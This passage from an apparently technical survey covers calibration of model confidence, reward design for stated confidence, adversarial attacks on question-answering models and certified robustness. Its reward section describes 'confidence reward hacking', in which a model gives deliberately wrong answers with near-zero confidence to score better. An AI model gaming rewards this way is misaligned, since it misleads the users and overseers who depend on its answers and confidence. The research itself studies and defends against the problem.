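| Kamath's features plus types of word | 63.6% | 82.9 | 76.1 |
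| The same plus LIME attributions | 70.3% | 92.3 | 84.2 |

RoBERTa got about 62% of these questions exactly right, so predicting "correct" every time would have been almost as accurate as using raw confidence. The quarter of answers it was most confident in had an F1 only 4.4 points above the average. With attributions, the top quarter reached an F1 of 92.3, about the same as RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD. Ye and Durrett also averaged F1 over all levels of coverage, and this average rose from 70.9 to 83.9. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which had no misleading sentences inserted, it rose by only 2.0 and 2.5 points.

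These gains depended on the training data. Calibrators trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA scored 69.3 and 68.8 on adversarial SQuAD, slightly worse than raw confidence. A calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD was also worse than raw confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Ye and Durrett did not find this surprising, because the AddSent distractors are so artificial and specific.

Transfer worked better when both training and testing included ordinary SQuAD questions. A calibrator trained on SQuAD and TriviaQA, without distractors, raised the average F1 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD from 85.0 to 90.9, compared with only 85.6 for Kamath's features. Attributions can therefore carry some information about an unfamiliar attack, although part of the gain may come from ranking ordinary questions above edited ones.

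LIME also takes a lot of computation, since it has to run the model many times for each question. If the model can be retrained, the 500 edited examples are better used to train it than to train a calibrator. When Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa on them, its F1 on adversarial SQuAD rose from 68.0 to 84.3, and its raw confidence then gave an average of 92.7 over all levels of coverage, compared with 83.9 for the calibrator. A separate calibrator makes more sense for a model that is available only through a paid service and that the user cannot retrain.

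Later work used the same approach with different features. *CATfOOD* (2023) added attention-based and gradient-based explanations, along with vectors that represent the meaning of the most influential words. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) used agreement between several specialised versions of a language model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fitted a calibrator on TriviaQA and used it on Natural Questions without refitting. It notes that no statistical guarantee holds after such a change of dataset.

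Even when its guarantee holds, conformal abstention can limit the probability that a system gives a wrong answer to a randomly chosen question, but this is not the probability that an answer a user receives is wrong. If a system answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, the first probability is 5% and the second is 10%.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Language models can also learn to state better confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. From the usual reward of one point for a correct answer, they subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

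$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2,$$

which is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, and only 0.20 if it states 1. The model also has a reason to give its best answer, since $p^2$ rises with $p$.

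Other penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than the model's best answer. Suppose the reward is $1+\log q$ for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Stating accurate confidence still maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right then gets −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero gets almost 0. The wrong answer scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem below 50%.

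Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and found it on some questions in real datasets. They worked out which rewards prevent it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

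- $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
- The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.
- That highest expected reward goes up as the chance of being right goes up.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the test proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and a model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$. Imagine that a model takes this test at every threshold from 0 to 1, using its stated confidence to decide when to answer, and receives a weighted average of the results. Any such average satisfies the three conditions, as long as every threshold has a positive weight. With weights of $2(1-t)$, the average for a correct answer is

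$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and for a wrong answer it is $-c^2$. This is exactly Damani's reward. Other weights make overconfidence or underconfidence the cheaper mistake, and the trained models tended to err in the corresponding direction.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence for an answer. The last two columns average the results on six other datasets.

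| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE elsewhere | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Reward for correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
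| Reward with Brier penalty, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling could not have done. With the ordinary reward, stated confidence had been no better than chance at this. But the ordinary model's answer probability ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better still, with an AUC of 0.72, and Platt scaling could have reduced its calibration error without changing that ranking. The case for the new reward is stronger on the other datasets, where its AUC was 0.68 against 0.60 for answer probability, though its ECE of 0.21 there is still large.

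*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. In both cases, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct for the text the model has just read. A model could earn the full reward and still be unable to tell which of its answers would change if a distractor were added later. Training it to predict this would require running each question again after an edit to the text and scoring the stated confidence against whether the answer stayed the same.

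### Calibrated scores that ignore the answer

A confidence score can do well on the usual measures without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question had a random difficulty that set the chance of a right answer. One of their scores equaled this chance, so if answers to a question were right 70% of the time, all ten got 0.7, including the wrong ones. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUC was 0.83. The AUC is high because easy questions have more right answers and the score ranks questions correctly by difficulty, even though it cannot distinguish between answers to the same question.

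They proposed three tests to expose such scores:

- **Robustness** asks whether confidence stays the same when the wording of the instructions changes. They used ten wordings, kept those that produced an equivalent answer, and subtracted the average standard deviation of the confidence from 1.
- **Stability** asks whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and made the same calculation within the largest group.
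- **Sensitivity** asks whether answers with different meanings get different confidence. It is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, less the average difference within the largest group, ignoring the sign of the result.

Suppose the largest group has two answers, with confidence 0.8 and 0.9, and the smallest has one, with confidence 0.5. The standard deviation in the largest group is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. Confidence differs by an average of 0.35 between the groups and 0.05 within the largest (counting each answer's zero difference from itself), so sensitivity is 0.30. The score in the simulation had perfect stability and zero sensitivity.

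The robustness test leaves out every wording that changed the answer. It therefore measures whether confidence stays steady when the answer does, but it cannot show whether low confidence predicts a changed answer.

They applied the tests to ten ways of measuring confidence in 11 language models, with GPT-4o judging which answers were equivalent. Robustness and stability were high everywhere, at 0.86 or more. Sensitivity was never above 0.28 for any method on any dataset. These are some of the results on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, averaged over the models:

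| Source of confidence | ECE | AUC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the model's state after the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Classifier that reads its state after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
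| Probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The classifier in the first row is a real counterpart of the simulated score. It makes its estimate before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to a question the same confidence. It still had the best average rank over all the measures and datasets. Such a score could help decide which questions to pass to a person, but it couldn't show that a distractor had changed the model's answer unless the edited passage also changed the estimate.

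High sensitivity is useful only if the differences track correctness, as they did for some methods. When the two groups of answers differed in correctness as well as meaning, sensitivity was 0.116 higher for the "True" probability and 0.100 higher for the classifier that reads the state after the answer.

The last two rows show a weakness in the tests. Platt scaling squeezed the scores closer together without changing their order, so the AUC stayed at 0.84. But the smaller differences between scores improved robustness and stability and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, which makes the score look steadier but less responsive to the answer.

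## Does robustness training make confidence more trustworthy?

Training a model to resist small edits to its input usually lowers its confidence, which helps if the model was overconfident. But lower confidence is not always better calibrated, and it does not guarantee that an answer will stay the same after an edit. A score computed from many randomly edited copies of the input can give such a guarantee, but for text it covers only limited kinds of edit. Most of the evidence on robustness and confidence comes from image classifiers, and few studies test the connection in question answering.

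### Easily flipped images

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether classifiers are most overconfident on images whose predicted labels are easiest to change. For each test image, they searched for the smallest pixel change that altered the predicted label. They ranked the images by the size of this change, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy in each group.

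Confidence was lower in the easily flipped groups, as expected from the margin model, but accuracy was lower still. Overconfidence was therefore generally worst on the fragile images, while the calibration error on the most robust ones was close to zero. This pattern held on three datasets, except that the most fragile group in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggested that the larger training set had reduced overfitting.

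Temperature scaling applies one correction to every image, so it cannot correct the fragile images more than the rest. Qin and colleagues instead changed the training labels by a different amount in each group. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The softened label for group $r$ is

$$\tilde{p}_r = (1-\varepsilon_r)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon_r}{Z},$$

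where $p$ is the ordinary label, $Z$ the number of classes and $\varepsilon_r$ the amount of softening. With ten classes and $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the network's own probability is 0.91, so training no longer rewards an ever larger margin.

After each pass through the training data, the method adjusts the correct class's share of the label, $\tilde{p}_r^{\text{correct}}$, using held-out images that are about as easy to flip:

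$$\tilde{p}_r^{\text{correct}} \leftarrow \tilde{p}_r^{\text{correct}} - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r).$$

If a group's confidence is 0.90, its accuracy is 0.80 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the share falls by 0.01. Qin and colleagues could not group the training images by confidence instead, because the network was almost 100% confident in all of them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the method cut ECE from 2.5% to 0.6%, slightly better than the 0.8% from temperature scaling. The advantage was larger on images with blur, noise and similar damage, where ECE fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, compared with 10.1% from softening every label equally. Accuracy hardly changed. The method trains only on unaltered images, and its purpose is to correct confidence on fragile images, not to make their predictions harder to change.

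### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training aims to make a model's answers harder to change. It alters training examples to fool the model and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary classifiers of the same designs. The adversarially trained models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers.

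This result is narrower than the title suggests. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence in wrong answers, so a model could improve on this measure by lowering its confidence in every answer, even if it became underconfident. They also found that ordinary and adversarially trained models were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, both on unaltered images and under an unfamiliar attack. The adversarially trained models had a clear advantage only under an attack like those in their training.

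Two other studies measured calibration directly. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found much larger calibration errors in adversarially trained models, even on unattacked images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used smaller alterations in training and found that calibration was only slightly worse on clean images and clearly better on corrupted ones.

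| Study | Test images | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emde and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| Emde and colleagues | ImageNet | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| *On the effectiveness of adversarial training* | CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| *On the effectiveness of adversarial training* | CIFAR-10, damaged | 16.6% | 10.5% |

Emde's ImageNet model was probably underconfident after adversarial training, because its calibration error fell to 0.9% when its confidence rose. A model can therefore be less overconfident but worse calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues reported a lower average ECE for adversarially trained models than for ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, but their figure for the ordinary models, 0.67, is far too high for confident models that are usually right.

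The studies by Qin and Grabinski are now dated, and both are about images. Their results may not carry over to question answering, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, whereas any edit to a sentence must add, remove or replace at least a whole character or word.

### Tests on question answering

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applied adversarial training to models such as BERT and RoBERTa by altering the vectors that represent the words, not the words themselves. It reports large gains on adversarial SQuAD, but higher accuracy does not show whether the models also became less confident in their remaining errors.

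Ye and Durrett's experiment with 500 edited examples, described in the previous section, gives more direct evidence. Training on these examples made RoBERTa more accurate on adversarial SQuAD and made its raw confidence better at ranking good answers above bad ones. The gap between the average F1 over all levels of coverage and the F1 on all the questions grew from 2.9 points to 8.4. But the training and test questions had the same kind of distractor, so the improvement might not extend to other edits. The experiment also measured confidence only after the edit, so it didn't test whether confidence beforehand predicts a changed answer.

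*CATfOOD* tested a different kind of training, in which RoBERTa learned from SQuAD together with slightly different questions and answers written by language models. On datasets other than SQuAD, this improved both RoBERTa's answers and the performance of calibrators that relied on its confidence. More varied questions led to larger improvements. This is not strictly adversarial training, because the researchers did not choose the questions to fool RoBERTa. The new questions also had their own answers, so RoBERTa learned to respond to changes as well as to ignore them.

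A calibrator can also make a model more robust. In *Using calibrator to improve robustness in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022), a calibrator rescored the model's candidate answers, and the system returned the one with the highest new score. Performance on adversarial questions rose by 1% when the calibrator had trained only on ordinary questions and by more than 10% when it had also trained on adversarial ones. As with the calibrators in the previous section, most of the benefit came from training on examples of the attack.

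### Extreme confidence can look like robustness

A model can appear robust simply because its confidence is so extreme that an attack fails to find the edits that would change its answer. Many attacks on text try small edits and build on those that most reduce confidence in the current answer. If an answer's score leads by 4 and an edit reduces the lead to 3, confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attacker can see that the edit helped. If the model's scores were ten times larger, the same edit would reduce the lead from 40 to 30, and confidence would change by less than one part in ten trillion. The attacker would learn almost nothing, even though the same edits would still change the answer.

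Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. They raised its confidence with a temperature far below 1, which left every prediction unchanged, and then attacked it with small spelling changes. They also tested five forms of adversarial training, two of which appear in the table. One of these, DDi-AT, produced extreme confidence as a side effect of a step that normalises the training updates.

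| Version of the model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | The same, after correcting the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 89.0% | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, confidence raised | 99.98% | 89.0% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial training (DDi-AT) | 99.97% | 87.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 97.6% | 88.2% | 26.1% | – |

For the last column, they fitted a temperature on held-out reviews, ran the attack on the rescaled model, and gave the resulting reviews to the original model. The apparent gains almost disappeared. DDi-AT had seemed to make the model three times as robust, but after the correction it did slightly worse than PGD training, which had looked less impressive.

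Evaluations should correct the scale of a model's confidence before measuring its robustness. Temperature scaling on held-out data was enough for the overconfident models. It failed for a version whose confidence had been pushed down to almost exactly 50%, so Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

This problem affects only attacks that use the model's confidence. On SQuAD, it could distort the results of AddAny, which chooses its words using the model's output probabilities, or TASA, which looks for words that lower confidence. AddSent uses only the model's answers, so rescaling would not change its result. Nor would it affect results for typos, paraphrases and other edits that people choose without looking at the model's scores.

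Raina and colleagues also achieved a real improvement by training with a temperature of 200. This pulls the probabilities together, so the network has to push its scores further apart to lower the loss. With the scale corrected, accuracy under the spelling attack rose from 21.1% to 35.2%, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell by one point. All these results come from classifiers in the BERT family, and the effect may differ in language models that write their answers.

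### A score that guarantees stability

In randomised smoothing, confidence does come with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to an image classifier as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the labels.
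3. Return the most common label, with the share of copies that received it as the score.

If the most common label has a share of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no edit smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies, and the size of an edit is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the safe radius is 1.28 times the noise level. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.25 times the noise level, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.33 times.

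The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the observed shares. With two labels, that classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the edit. An edit of size $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies towards the boundary, and the winning share falls from 0.9 to $\Phi(1.28 - d/\sigma)$. The label could change only once this share falls to one half, which happens when $d$ is 1.28 times $\sigma$. In the earlier margin model, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the margin, and an edit of size $d$ can lower it by at most $d/\sigma$. There is no such limit on how far an edit can lower an ordinary softmax score, so two answers with 90% confidence can require edits of very different sizes to change them.

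The guarantee applies only to the vote. The underlying classifier can still change its label on the original image, and a stable label can still be wrong. Certification also takes a lot of computation, because it has to estimate the true vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image and left a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. If the vote is too close, the method gives no label.

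More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. With the best noise level for a radius of 0.5, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and both right and provably stable on 49%. At a radius of 3, these figures were 44% and 12%. Even a radius of 1 is small, since it allows a change of 25 brightness levels out of 255 in 100 pixel values.

A guarantee that a model's label will not change under attack does not cover its confidence. Emde and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate an image classifier's confidence without changing its answer, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can also shift the confidence that language models state.

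Emde and colleagues therefore certify calibration too. Smoothing can give lower and upper limits on each confidence after any edit of a given size. The Brier score is worst when every right answer is at its lower limit and every wrong one is at its upper limit. Suppose a right answer has confidence 0.8, with limits of 0.7 and 0.9, and a wrong one has confidence 0.6, with limits of 0.5 and 0.7. The average Brier score is 0.20 before any edit and at most 0.29 after one. The worst ECE is harder to find because a change in confidence can also move an answer into another bin, and Emde and colleagues could only approximate it.

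### Guarantees for text

Words cannot change by a small numerical amount, so smoothing for text uses random substitutions instead of noise. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a list of up to 100 similar words and make copies of the text in which a random choice from the list replaces each word. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the old and new words have mostly the same list, so the random copies look much the same. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its list that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms. Swapping any or all of the words can then change each answer's share of the vote by at most

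$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The result is certain to survive if the top share exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2q$.

For example, if ten words each have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest have no synonyms, $q$ is 0.18 and the lead must exceed 0.37, so vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough. With 30 such words, the lead must exceed 0.91, so the vote must be nearly unanimous.

The method worked well on film reviews. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of them correctly, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. With smoothing, 87.35% were correct and provably safe from every combination of listed synonyms. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network reached only 24.92% by the same measure. Longer word lists make the vote steadier but damage the text. With lists of up to 1,000 words, the smaller network's ordinary accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 68%.

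*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to GPT-3.5, including on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that are close to question answering. It used 1,000 edited copies of each input. On average, answers to maths problems were certified against changes to 1.16 words, and topic labels for news articles against changes to 3.51. These figures apply to inputs from which a language model had already removed the less important words. Before it counts the votes, the method also discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, but its main theorem covers the vote over all the copies, so its guarantee is less secure than the one in *SAFER*.

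The same kind of vote can serve as a confidence score without any certificate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, edited each question several times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. With synonym substitution, the average ECE of three small open models on GSM8K was about 6%, compared with 11.5% when they sampled answers to the unedited question. But when a language model paraphrased the questions, average ECE over three datasets rose from 25% to 47%. Agreement across edited copies measures how often those edits change the answer, but not how the model would respond to a distractor that none of the copies contained.

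Other certificates cover more kinds of edit. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers four types of word-level change, and *CERT-ED* (2024) covers a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, using copies with words deleted at random. In principle, *CERT-ED* could protect against an added sentence, but only by deleting almost all of the passage. The distractor about Jeff Dean that Jia and Liang added to a SQuAD passage has 11 words. A copy of the edited passage is sure to match a copy of the original only if all 11 have been deleted. If nothing else is known about the model, this must happen in more than half of the copies to guarantee the answer, even when the original vote was unanimous. If each word is deleted with probability $d$, then $d^{11}$ must exceed 0.5, so $d$ must be at least 0.94. The model would have to answer the question from about 6% of the passage.
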